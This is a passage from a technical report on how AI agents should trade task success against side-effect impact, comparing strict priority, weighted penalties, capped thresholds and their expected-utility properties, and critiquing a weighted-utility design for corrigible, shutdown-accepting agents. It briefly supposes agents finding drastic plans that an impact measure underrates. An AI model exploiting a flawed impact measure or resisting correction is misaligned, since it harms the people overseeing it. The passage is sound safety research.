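- There is some ε for which the weighted sum ranks all pairs as strict priority does. This is false as soon as mixtures are allowed and the plans present a real trade-off between success and impact.

The convergence is pointwise but not uniform. The failure on other pairs may not matter if the agent always carries out its best plan, but it can matter during training, when the agent compares policies that are all far from the best one.

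The distinction bears on an argument that often comes up in online discussions of coherence, which defends strict priority as a limiting case of ordinary utility. If the utilities u₁, u₂ and so on are listed in order of priority, strict priority is the limit of maximizing u₁/a + u₂/a² + ⋯ as a grows. With two utilities, this is the weighted sum above, with ε = 1/a. Proponents compare strict priority to the delta function, an infinitely narrow spike that physicists treat as though it were an ordinary function because it is a limit of ordinary functions. They conclude that people can treat strict priority the same way, and that coherence arguments give no reason to reject it.

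This is right about each pair of lotteries taken separately. But no single ε, however small, makes an agent behave like one with strict priority, since for each ε there are choices on which the two differ. If there are infinitely many plans, the best choices also may not converge as ε shrinks.

### When the plans form a continuum

Suppose that for every success probability s from 0 up to, but not including, 1 there is a plan with impact s/(1 − s). Success of 0.9 has an impact of 9, and success of 0.99 has an impact of 99. The agent maximizes

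s − ε · s/(1 − s).

The derivative is 1 − ε/(1 − s)², which is zero when 1 − s = √ε. So for ε below 1, the best plan has s = 1 − √ε and an impact of 1/√ε − 1.

| Weight ε | Best success probability | Impact | Penalty εc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 99 | 0.0099 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 999 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.0001 |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the agent's chance of failure falls by a factor of 10 and its impact rises about tenfold. The impact grows without bound, and the agent's choices don't converge to any plan, because no plan succeeds with certainty. As with the broom, strict priority has no best choice here either, since for every plan there is a slightly more reliable one.

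As ε approaches 0, the impact grows without bound, but the score doesn't show it. The score equals (1 − √ε)², which converges smoothly to 1, and the penalty term shrinks towards zero. An engineer who monitored only the penalty would think the agent was having less impact.

A continuum of plans doesn't always end this badly. In the example from the section on multipliers, impact is 100 × (1 − √(1 − s)) and certain success is available at an impact of 100. The weighted optimum then has a success probability of 1 − 2,500ε² and an impact of 100 − 5,000ε, for ε up to 0.02. As ε shrinks, the choices approach the strict-priority plan, but no positive ε reaches it. Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that a strict-priority optimum is always a corner of the set of mixtures, so it is never a mixture of other points. In this example, though, only a zero weight on impact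 selects that corner, and a zero weight no longer breaks ties.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate a similar difference with a path-planning problem in which safety takes priority over path length. Under strict priority, the agent goes all the way around an unsafe region. A penalty on the time spent inside the region gives a shorter path that cuts through part of it.

Shrinking ε can also lead to a different choice from strict priority. In the earlier case where only D reaches 0.999 and plans with an impact of 30 come arbitrarily close to it, strict priority chooses D. For any positive ε, some plan with an impact of 30 scores higher than D, and another such plan always scores slightly higher still, so the weighted sum has no best choice. Its near-best choices all have an impact of 30, however small ε is. Bachtler excludes such cases by assuming that every weighted problem has a solution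 and that the set of achievable points, together with everything worse than them, contains its own boundary. Almost none of the paper's results on weights hold without the second assumption.

### Does the secondary goal ever matter?

Critics of strict priority reply to the limit argument that, in a noisy world, two options almost never have exactly the same expected value on the first quantity. Even a tiny difference there decides the choice, so the second quantity almost never affects it. Since tracking the second quantity takes effort, they argue, an agent with strict priority would do just as well to drop it.

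The critics are right about uncapped success. The two-step goal avoids their objection because it caps success, which makes exact ties common. Noise doesn't break these ties as long as the estimates stay above the threshold. Below the threshold, the cap has no effect and the objection applies in full.

### The capped version settles at a finite weight

Suppose the agent maximizes min(s, p) − εc, where s is the success probability of the whole policy, including any random mixing. With p = 0.95 and the six plans, it chooses as follows.

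| Weight ε | Single plans only | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.2 | N | N |
| 0.0167 to 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.0035 to 0.0167 | B | B |
| 0.0031 to 0.0035 | B | 2/7 B and 5/7 C |
| below 0.0031 | E | 2/7 B and 5/7 C |

When the weight on impact is below 0.0035, an agent that may randomize makes exactly the choice that solves the constrained problem, with an impact of 24.29. An agent limited to single plans does so when the weight is below 0.0031. It then chooses plan E, which no multiplier could make it choose.

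To see why, let m be the least expected impact that meets the threshold. The argument for strong duality showed that every policy satisfies c ≥ m + λ\*(s − p). For a policy that falls short of p, this gives

min(s, p) − εc ≤ p − εm − (1 − ελ\*)(p − s).

If ε is below 1/λ\*, the last term makes the score of a policy that misses the threshold less than p − εm, the score of the constrained solution. A policy that meets the threshold scores p − εc, which is highest when c equals m. So the best policies are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Here λ\* is 285.7, so 1/λ\* is 0.0035.

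In the continuous example, impact rises at a rate of 1/(1 − s)², which is 400 at s = 0.95, so the limit on ε is 1/400 = 0.0025. For any smaller ε, the agent stops at a success probability of 0.95 and an impact of 19. Without the cap, its impact would grow without bound as ε shrinks. With the cap, adding plan G to the six plans also has no effect, because the agent gets no credit for the extra reliability.

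This is an example of an exact penalty, a charge for violating a constraint that gives exactly the constrained solution once the charge is large enough. Maximizing min(s, p) − εc is the same as minimizing

c + (1/ε) · max(0, p − s),

which adds a charge of 1/ε for each unit of shortfall. The charge works because it stays steep right up to the threshold. If the agent saves 285.7 units of impact per unit of shortfall and pays more than that, it has no reason to fall short at all. A squared penalty, K · max(0, p − s)², flattens out near the threshold, so the agent always falls a little short. For the six plans its best shortfall is 285.7/(2K), which is 0.014 for K = 10,000 and 0.00014 for K = 1,000,000.

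The exact penalty works for a whole range of ε and leaves no tie to resolve, whereas the Lagrangian requires exactly the right λ and even then leaves B and C tied. The exact penalty is the Lagrangian with a ceiling on the multiplier. If the agent picks the policy, and λ then takes the value between 0 and 1/ε that is worst for the agent, λ will be 0 when the policy exceeds the threshold and 1/ε when it falls short, which gives the exact penalty. So capping λ in the search for λ\*, as recommended in the section on multipliers, already amounts to using a small fixed weight on impact.

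The drawback is that min(s, p) − εc is not an expected utility. With ε = 0.002, B scores 0.88 and C scores 0.89, but the best mixture of the two scores 0.901. Under an expected utility, a mixture never scores higher than both of its parts. Because the cap applies to the overall success probability, standard planning methods that work backwards from the last step don't apply directly. A linear program can still solve the problem by maximizing t − εc, where t is an extra variable that can't exceed s or p.

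### When the threshold is out of reach

Sugishita and Carvalho also examine penalties of this type in bilevel programs, where one party decides first and a second party then optimizes its own objective. They show that a penalty above a certain size gives the original solution, provided that the original problem has a feasible solution and the penalized objective can't improve without limit. Their examples show that both conditions are necessary, although an earlier published theorem left out the second.

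The second condition always holds for impact, because impact can't go below zero. The first fails whenever no plan reaches the threshold. In the paper's example of this, solving the penalized problem gives a solution that misses the constraint by a full unit, whatever the size of the penalty. A designer should therefore always check the resulting policy's success probability, since the method produces a policy even when none reaches the threshold.

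A fixed weight may produce a better choice than the two-step goal. Suppose the only options are N, A, B and the drastic plan, which has a success probability of 0.901 and an impact of 5,000. The two-step goal selects the drastic plan. With ε = 0.002, the drastic plan scores 0.901 − 10 and B scores 0.88, so the agent chooses B. At this weight, the agent accepts at most 5 units of additional impact per percentage point of success probability, even when no available plan reaches the threshold.

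The same limit makes the agent miss some thresholds that it could reach. In the example with a gentle plan at 0.94 and a drastic plan at 1,000 units of impact, λ\* is 16,500, so the agent reaches 0.95 only if ε is below 0.00006. With ε = 0.002, it always follows the gentle plan. No weight gives the constrained answer for every set of plans, with or without a cap. But the cap removes the dependence on drastic plans far above the threshold, and where the agent still departs from the constrained answer, its choices seem fairly close to what someone who says "95% or so" would want.

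### Limiting the size of the second term

Another way to imitate strict priority is to limit how much the second term can ever contribute. One proposal from the same online discussions starts from the thought that nobody would give up a billion euros for a one-in-a-trillion chance of lengthening a life by a microsecond. It maximizes the average of

U + (a/2) · tanh(V),

where U has priority, V is secondary, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The second term can vary by at most a. An increase of a or more in U therefore always outweighs any change in V, while for smaller differences in U the two trade off.

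This works when the first quantity changes in jumps. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, any a up to 1 guarantees that every successful outcome beats every failed one. But the agent chooses between plans, and their success probabilities can differ by far less than a. With a = 1, V = −c/100 and each plan's impact treated as certain, B scores 0.850, C scores 0.824 and D scores 0.517, so the agent chooses B. Every successful outcome still beats every failed one, yet the agent gives up 0.099 of success probability to reduce impact. The agent chooses D if a is below 0.029, but a new plan with a smaller advantage in success probability would need a smaller a.

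The problem is worse for impact, because once the impact is large, increasing it further barely lowers the score. Going from 1,000 units to any larger number, however catastrophic, lowers the score by at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ in this example, so a gain of a few billionths in success would justify it. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the opposite, a bounded utility for the task and an unbounded penalty on impact, which is clearly better for an agent meant to limit its side effects.

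### Weight gaps in a proposal for corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses weights in place of strict priority to design agents that stay open to correction and shutdown. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from highest weight to lowest: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights satisfy α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Low impact ranks above the task, which reverses the order in the two-step goal.

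The weights have to satisfy three further conditions, where B is now a bound on the size of the task utility:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

|c_min| lies between 0 and 1 and seems to be the smallest impact penalty that counts as a violation. The third condition is then the δ/M rule again, with |c_min| as the gap in the higher-ranked quantity and 2B as the range of the lower one. With B = 1, α₅ = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, the weight on low impact has to exceed 20. With |c_min| = 0.001 it has to exceed 2,000, and if violations can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough. The other two conditions are easier to satisfy because approval and truthfulness score either +1 or −1, so the gap between scores is fixed.

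In a game with a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and otherwise does the task as well as it can. If the agent learns the utilities with some error, the probability of a violation is at most the total error times the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. Weights that barely meet the conditions therefore give weak guarantees. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet them for |c_min| = 0.1, but the smallest margin is 0.1, so a total error of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 11% on the probability of a violation.

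The guarantee for many rounds is much harder to use. It requires each margin to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next round's reward relative to this one's. The third margin, |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Agents that plan ahead usually have a discount factor close to 1. Enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't satisfy the condition as stated, because the required margin grows with the weights.

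## Whether a real-valued utility can represent the goal

The capped score min(s, p) − εc assigns a real number to every policy, but it isn't an expected utility. So saying that a goal "has a utility function" can mean that it has a ranking function, which gives one policy a higher number than another exactly when the first is preferred under the goal. It can also mean that the goal has an expected utility, which gives each outcome a number and ranks policies by the average.

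An expected utility always gives a ranking function, because it assigns each policy a number, its average utility. With a suitable fallback, a ranking function can represent the constrained problem, but an expected utility can't. If the agent may randomize, neither can represent the two-step goal.

### Numbers for whole policies

The constrained problem on its own doesn't compare policies that miss the threshold, so it violates completeness. Suppose the designer adds a fallback under which every policy that reaches the threshold beats every policy that misses it, and the agent prefers more success among those that miss it. Then this is a ranking function:

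V = 1/(1 + c) if s ≥ p, and V = s − p otherwise.

A policy that reaches the threshold gets the utility 1/(1 + c), which falls as its impact c rises, and any other policy gets a negative number. The best mixture of B and C gets 0.0395, E gets 0.0370, C 0.0323, D 0.0050, B −0.05, A −0.15 and N −0.95. Only the order of these numbers matters, so e⁻ᶜ would work as well as 1/(1 + c).

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the same order under the name "ConSat". Its ranking function equals s up to the threshold. Above the threshold, it equals p plus the largest possible impact minus the policy's impact, so the designer has to know the largest possible impact in advance. The printed formula also puts a policy exactly on the threshold, such as E, in the wrong branch. Replacing "≤" with "<" corrects this.

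The two-step goal ranks policies slightly differently from V. Suppose plan B has a rival with the same success probability of 0.90 and an impact of 5,000. V gives both plans −0.05, so if no plan reaches the threshold, an agent that maximizes V might follow either. An agent with the two-step goal follows B because its impact is lower. No ranking function can include this tie-break once mixtures are available. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no ranking function can represent strict priority, and his argument applies here.

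1. Take any success probability s above 0 and below 0.95. The agent can reach exactly s by mixing N with C or by mixing N with D, and the mixture with D has more impact. For s = 0.5 the impacts are about 15 and 100.
2. Suppose a ranking function exists. It gives the mixture with C a higher number than the mixture with D, so there is a gap between the two numbers. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction of whole numbers.
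3. At a higher success probability, both mixtures rank above both mixtures at s. The gaps for different values of s therefore don't overlap, and each contains a different fraction.
4. This would pair every real number between 0 and 0.95 with a fraction of its own. But it is possible to list all fractions one after another, and it is impossible to list all real numbers in an interval. So the ranking function can't exist.

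The obstacle is minor in practice. If the agent is limited to the six plans, a ranking function exists because the designer can number them from 6 down to 1. A ranking function also exists if the agent measures success probability in steps of, say, a billionth. A designer who wants impact to count below the threshold can use s − p − εc there, and accept that the agent will give up a little success probability for a large reduction in impact.

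A more practical drawback of V is that it jumps at the threshold. Suppose the agent follows E with probability 1 − q and does nothing otherwise. For any q > 0, this policy misses the threshold and ranks below C, but at q = 0 it is E and ranks above C. No continuous function can match this order. Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for any objective that is a smooth function of expected totals, in which the agent improves its policy by small steps in whichever direction raises the function. V has no slope at the threshold for this method to follow. The capped score min(s, p) − εc suits such a method better because it has only a kink there, not a jump. For small enough ε, it has the same best policies as the constrained problem.

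### Numbers for outcomes

An observer cannot determine V from a single finished run. If an agent completes its task with an impact of 30, V for its policy could be 0.0323 or negative, depending on how likely the policy was to succeed. With an expected utility, the observer could assign a number to each run and average the numbers over many runs. No such numbers exist for the two-step goal, or for the constrained problem with the fallback above, because both violate the independence axiom.

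| Policy | Success probability | Expected impact | Reaches 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 10 | no |
| C | 0.97 | 30 | yes |
| B with probability 0.4, otherwise D | 0.959 | 124 | yes |
| C with probability 0.4, otherwise D | 0.987 | 132 | yes |

The agent prefers C to B because only C reaches the threshold. When each is mixed with D at a 40% share, both mixtures reach the threshold, and the agent prefers the one with B because it has less impact. Independence requires the agent to prefer the mixture with C. If the agent maximized expected utility, the difference in expected utility between the two mixtures would be 0.4 times the difference between C and B, so it couldn't change sign. The same reversal occurs whenever the share is at most 49.5%. With a larger share, the mixture with B misses the threshold, and the agent prefers the mixture with C again.

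The agent's best policy in the running example is a mixture of B and C, and preferring that mixture to C violates independence. The agent prefers C to B, and mixing C with itself leaves C unchanged, so under independence it should also prefer C to any mixture of the two.

The reversal isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose someone runs a fleet of agents, 60% of which already follow D, and cares only about the fleet's overall failure rate. The other agents can then follow B, because D exceeds the success threshold by enough to make up for B's shortfall. The choice is harder to defend for a single agent that draws a plan at random, because if it draws B, it follows a plan that misses the threshold. Whether anyone could exploit the agent through this violation depends on how it plans over time.

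### Why the cap is responsible

Suppose C′ is a plan with the same impact as C but a success probability of 0.999. An agent that gives no credit for success probability beyond 0.95 considers C and C′ equally good. Mixing each plan half and half with doing nothing gives success probabilities of 0.485 and 0.4995, both with an impact of 15. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between these mixtures too. But both are below the threshold, where the agent prefers a higher success probability, so it prefers the mixture with C′.

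An expected utility therefore can't represent both indifference to reliability above 95% and a preference for more of it below 95%, because if extra success is worth nothing at one level of reliability, it is worth nothing at any level. This holds however the designer writes the goal, as long as the cap applies to the probability. If the designer instead caps the payoff of each outcome, all four axioms hold, but the agent chooses D.

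*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that constrained problems in general can violate independence. In its example, an agent moves left (L) or right (R) twice, and each of the four possible histories earns two kinds of reward.

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximizes the expected first reward while keeping the expected second reward at least 0. An even mixture of RL and RR earns 0.5 of the first reward and 0 of the second, so it meets the condition. LL earns more of the first reward but violates the condition, so the agent prefers the mixture. Mixing each option evenly with RR reverses this preference, as it did with B and C. The mixture of RL and RR becomes one quarter RL and three quarters RR, which earns 0.25 of the first reward. LL becomes half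 LL and half RR, which meets the condition and earns 0.5.

They also give an example against continuity, but it wrongly relies on RR violating the condition, when their own table gives RR a second reward of 1. The example works with LR instead. The agent prefers an even mixture of RL and RR to an even mixture of LR and RR, since both meet the condition and the first earns more. It prefers both mixtures to LR alone, which violates the condition. But no mixture of the best and worst options is as good as the middle one, because any share of LR, however small, makes the mixture violate the condition, and with no LR it is just the best option, which is strictly better than the middle one. Plans E, C and B also break continuity, because E ranks above C and C above B, yet any mixture of E and B misses the threshold.

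### What strict priority keeps

Strict priority without a cap satisfies independence because it compares s first and c second, and mixing two policies with the same third one shrinks their differences in s and c without changing the signs. In the table above, the mixture with C is still preferred, because 0.987 is more than 0.959.

Hausner's theorem therefore applies, so the designer can give each outcome a list of numbers whose averages, compared entry by entry, rank policies as the goal does. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such lists more directly. Strict priority needs two entries. The first is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the second is minus the impact. Their averages are s and −c.

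The list is less unique than an ordinary utility, because the designer may add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any preference. An agent with the pair (success, −impact) behaves exactly like one with (success, 1,000 × success − impact), because the second entry matters only when comparing policies with equal success. The second entry therefore doesn't measure how much impact a success is worth.

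A single number can also replace the pair if it need not be real. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* covers utilities that take values in number systems with infinitely small quantities. If ω is positive but smaller than every positive real number, then the expected value of success − ω × impact ranks policies exactly as strict priority does. This is a rigorous version of letting the weight ε shrink to zero. Neither lists nor infinitesimals can represent the capped goal, because expected values of either kind satisfy independence and the capped goal does not.

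Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if only a single infinitely bad outcome violates continuity. The bad outcome gets the pair (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets 0 followed by an ordinary utility. The average of the first entry is then the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, minus 1. If task failure is the bad outcome, all failures count as equally bad. Among policies with the same success probability, the agent would compare only the impact of successful runs, so a broom that floods the workshop when it fails would rank no lower than an otherwise identical one that fails harmlessly. A designer who wants to limit the impact of failures should use the pair (success, −impact).

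Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that strict priority keeps a property of ordinary reward problems. If the task has finitely many states and later rewards count for less, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. Constrained problems lack this property, and their best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start, as in Szepesvári's two-state example. They attribute the difference to independence and conclude that continuity isn't what guarantees simple optimal policies.

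The following table compares five goals when mixtures are available.

| Goal | Independence | Continuity | Ranking function | Expected utility | May need randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, s − εc | yes | yes | yes | real numbers | no |
| Strict priority without a cap | yes | no | no | lists of numbers | no |
| Capped score, min(s, p) − εc | no | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Constrained problem, ranked by success below p | no | no | yes | none | yes |
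| Two-step goal | no | no | no | none | yes |

Strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, and the constrained problem violates both continuity and independence. The constraint isn't the cause, because the two-step goal already violates both. Restating that goal as a constrained problem therefore loses no further axiom and provides a function that ranks policies, but the function ignores differences in impact between equally reliable policies below the threshold.

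### From utilities to rewards

Reinforcement learning requires still more than an expected utility, because the agent receives a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer can turn any expected utility over whole histories into a reward by making each step's reward the change in utility at that step. Calculating that change may require remembering the whole history so far, but most methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

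"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" proves that a Markov reward can represent preferences exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference". Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

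In the parcel task without a cap, suppose a run's utility is λ if the agent never drops the parcel and 0 otherwise, minus the impact. Once the agent drops the parcel, further drops don't matter, so the factor for that step would have to be 0. But impact still matters as much as before, so the factor would also have to be 1. No Markov reward can therefore express this utility unless the state includes the memory bit from the Lagrangian method. Adding the bit doesn't make the capped goal expressible, because that goal already violates independence.

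Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion without using axioms. They consider rules that rank policies by several expected totals, such as success and impact, and ask when one Markov reward gives the same ranking. If any reward does, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so only weighted sums need checking. Since no λ makes the agent choose E, no weighted sum gives the required order for the six plans, even without mixtures.

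The result applies to the threshold order except when the threshold makes no difference, which happens when no policy exceeds it, every policy reaches it, or success and impact rank all policies the same way. Strict priority also fails the test, except in similar degenerate cases.

### Several acceptable policies

A designer may not care about the whole ranking and may only want the agent to follow one of the acceptable policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) find tasks of this kind that no Markov reward can express, and they find the same for tasks defined by rankings of policies or rankings of histories. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

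Constrained problems naturally produce this pattern. Suppose a courier robot gets a parcel for one of two equally likely addresses. For either address, the easy route succeeds with probability 0.92 and has an impact of 5, while the careful route succeeds with probability 0.98 and has an impact of 15.

| Careful route at | Success probability | Expected impact | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither address | 0.92 | 5 | no |
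| the first only | 0.95 | 10 | yes |
| the second only | 0.95 | 10 | yes |
| both | 0.98 | 15 | no |

For any reward, the expected totals of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses both routes once at each address. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, it makes all four optimal.

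Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. It calculates how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses a linear program to look for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than the others. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and reports failure if no such reward exists. It requires a complete model of the environment.

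In their experiments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could represent some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They warn that such trends may be specific to their small environments. Random sets also don't much resemble the solutions of constrained problems, so the experiments mostly show that the failures also occur outside contrived cases.

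### One reward for one environment

One could reasonably reply that the designer needs the agent to do the right thing in one environment, and doesn't need a utility that ranks every conceivable lottery. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simple real-valued reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. One such reward gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. A designer can therefore make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state the unique optimum. If the agent has to follow a single plan, a reward of 0 for choosing E and −1 for choosing anything else produces the right choice, although no value of λ does.

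For the mixture of B and C to be optimal, the reward must make both plans optimal. Every mixture of B and C is then optimal, including always following B, as with the tie at λ\*. A reward can therefore make the wanted mixture optimal, but not the only optimal policy.

One weakness of the reply is that the designer must already know that E is the answer to write a reward that permits only E. Such a reward can encode the solution of the constrained problem but doesn't help anyone find it. Skalse and Abate also argue that training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so a reward should rank the imperfect policies correctly too. A reward that gives −1 to everything except E doesn't do this, because D and doing nothing get the same reward. This matters a great deal for a learning agent but hardly at all for a planner that solves a small linear program exactly.

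The reward may also fail when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. The threshold goal is an example. Suppose an agent has a gentle plan with an impact of 10 and a careful plan with an impact of 30, and each plan's probability of success depends on the weather.

| Weather | Gentle plan succeeds | Careful plan succeeds | Plan that the goal selects |
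|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.95 | 0.99 | gentle, which reaches 0.95 with less impact |
| Stormy | 0.85 | 0.84 | gentle, which is more reliable |
| Wet | 0.90 | 0.915 | careful, which is more reliable |

Suppose the designer sets a reward for each plan's success and another for its failure, and these rewards don't depend on the weather. The difference between the gentle plan's expected reward and the careful plan's is a weighted sum of their success probabilities plus a constant. Both probabilities in wet weather are halfway between their values in dry and stormy weather, so the difference is halfway between too. If the agent chooses the gentle plan in dry and stormy weather, it therefore also chooses it in wet weather, when the goal requires the careful plan. The designer can write a correct reward for each kind of weather, but no single reward that ignores the weather is correct for all three.

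## Fixed threshold or fixed exchange rate when costs change

The weather in the last example changed the plans' chances of success. The plans' impacts can also change, because the agent becomes more capable or moves somewhere more fragile.

Two agents agree on the original six plans. The first has a fixed threshold of 0.95. The second has a fixed exchange rate between success and impact. It always maximizes λs − c with λ = 285.7, and it breaks its tie between B and C by mixing them in the proportion that matches the first agent's choice. Now suppose every plan's impact changes by the same factor.

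| Factor on every impact | Agent with a fixed threshold | Agent with a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | success 0.95, impact 2,429 | does nothing |
| 10 | success 0.95, impact 242.9 | A: success 0.80, impact 40 |
| 1 | success 0.95, impact 24.29 | success 0.95, impact 24.29 |
| 0.1 | success 0.95, impact 2.43 | C: success 0.97, impact 3 |
| 0.01 | success 0.95, impact 0.243 | D: success 0.999, impact 2 |

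The threshold agent follows the same mixture of B and C in every row, because multiplying all the impacts by the same number doesn't change which policy meets the threshold with the least impact. The multiplier that fits the threshold does change, to 2,857 when impacts rise tenfold and to 2.857 when they fall to a hundredth, so a fixed rate of 285.7 is ten times too low in the first case and a hundred times too high in the second.

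Once impacts have fallen to about a twentieth of their original size, D's extra impact over C drops below the 8.3 units that the fixed-rate agent will accept, and the agent switches to D. A utility with a fixed exchange rate therefore reproduces the threshold's cap at 0.95 only while the impacts stay roughly as they were.

With a continuum of plans, the fixed-rate agent's success probability keeps rising as impacts shrink. In the earlier example, where success probability s has an impact of s/(1 − s), a rate of 400 makes the agent stop at 0.95 with an impact of 19. If impacts shrink to a fraction k of their old values, the agent chooses a failure probability of √(k/400). At k = 0.01 it succeeds with probability 0.995 and has an impact of 1.99, while the threshold agent has an impact of 0.19. At k = 0.0001 it succeeds with probability 0.9995 and has about a hundred times the threshold agent's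 impact. Each gain in capability partly lowers the fixed-rate agent's impact and partly raises its success probability.

### The case for each

The fixed-rate agent isn't obviously wrong to move to D. Its impact is then 2, lower than the starting impact of every plan except N, and the owner gets a more reliable result. If c captures everything the designer cares about, the move looks worthwhile.

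The choice depends mainly on how far the designer trusts the impact measure c. Measured impacts may fall because the agent has found gentler ways to work, or because it has found drastic plans that c underrates. The fixed-rate agent responds the same way in both cases. The threshold agent gains nothing from reliability above 0.95, so it has less reason to choose drastic plans, although it will still choose one that reaches 0.95 with lower measured impact than the alternatives. I think the threshold therefore protects better against ambition, and this protection matters most for capable agents.

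The threshold agent's weakness is that it puts no limit on impact. In the top row it accepts an impact of 2,429 to paint a car, and it would accept 2 million if nothing else reached 0.95. The fixed-rate agent's expected impact can't exceed 285.7 in any environment, because doing nothing scores 0 and so it never follows a policy whose impact exceeds λs. It also maximizes an ordinary expected utility, so it avoids the violations of independence described in the previous section.

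A fixed rate also divides impact sensibly among several tasks. Suppose one agent faces the six plans and a second faces the earlier choice between a gentle plan (success 0.94, impact 10) and a drastic one (certain success, impact 1,000). With a threshold of 0.95 each, they complete 1.90 tasks on average, and their expected impacts are 24.29 and 175, or about 199 in total. With any common rate between 285.7 and 5,862, the first agent follows C and the second follows the gentle plan, so they complete 1.91 tasks on average with a total impact of 40. If the two tasks matter equally, the fixed rate gives both more success and less impact, because the thresholds make the second agent accept 16,500 units of impact per unit of added success probability, while the first accepts only 285.7.

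### Setting the strength of an impact penalty

Work on impact penalties has mostly used a fixed rate, so its designers have had to decide how strong to make it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, in which the agent receives

R − λ · PENALTY/SCALE.

Here λ multiplies the penalty, so a large λ means more caution, whereas elsewhere in this report it means less. PENALTY adds up, over a set of auxiliary goals, how much an action changes the agent's prospects on each goal compared with doing nothing. SCALE is the agent's total prospects on those goals if it does nothing. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty roughly independent of the units used to measure the auxiliary goals.

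The scaling also gives the search for λ an upper limit. In the researchers' small grid worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the net reward is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never goes to the goal, even though the researchers drew the auxiliary goals at random. When λ was small, the agent began to push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the side effect they were testing for. They suggest that a designer can lower λ until the agent does its job, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough.

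For the six plans, the same procedure starts with a low weight on success and raises it. Suppose the designer starts at 1 and doubles the weight after each trial. The agent does nothing up to 4, follows A from 8 to 32 and B from 64 to 256, and moves to C at 512, where the designer stops. Doubling can't skip C, because the agent chooses C at any weight from 285.7 to 5,862, a twentyfold range. The designer can be fairly sure of this margin without knowing D's exact figures. Success can't exceed 1, so a plan with an impact of 200 or more can't beat C until the weight reaches 170/0.03, or about 5,700. Multiplying the weight by 100 each time would skip C, going from 100 to 10,000, where the agent chooses D.

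This tuning works only for the impacts at the time it was done. If they later fall to a hundredth of their values, D becomes the best choice at any exchange rate above 58.6, and the agent tuned to 512 chooses it without further warning. Dividing impacts by a scale, as Turner and colleagues do, would help here. They mention that the designer can instead use the penalty of some mild action as the scale, and plan A could be that action. If every impact then falls by the same factor, the ratios stay the same and so does the agent's choice. But if only D's impact falls, say to 35, the scale doesn't change and the agent switches to D.

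### Experiments with penalties and constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement in deep learning. A penalty weight sets a trade-off instead of a required level, and they say that choosing it poorly means solving the wrong problem. With a constraint, they argue, the problem is still the right one, even if a poorly chosen step size for the multiplier means solving it badly.

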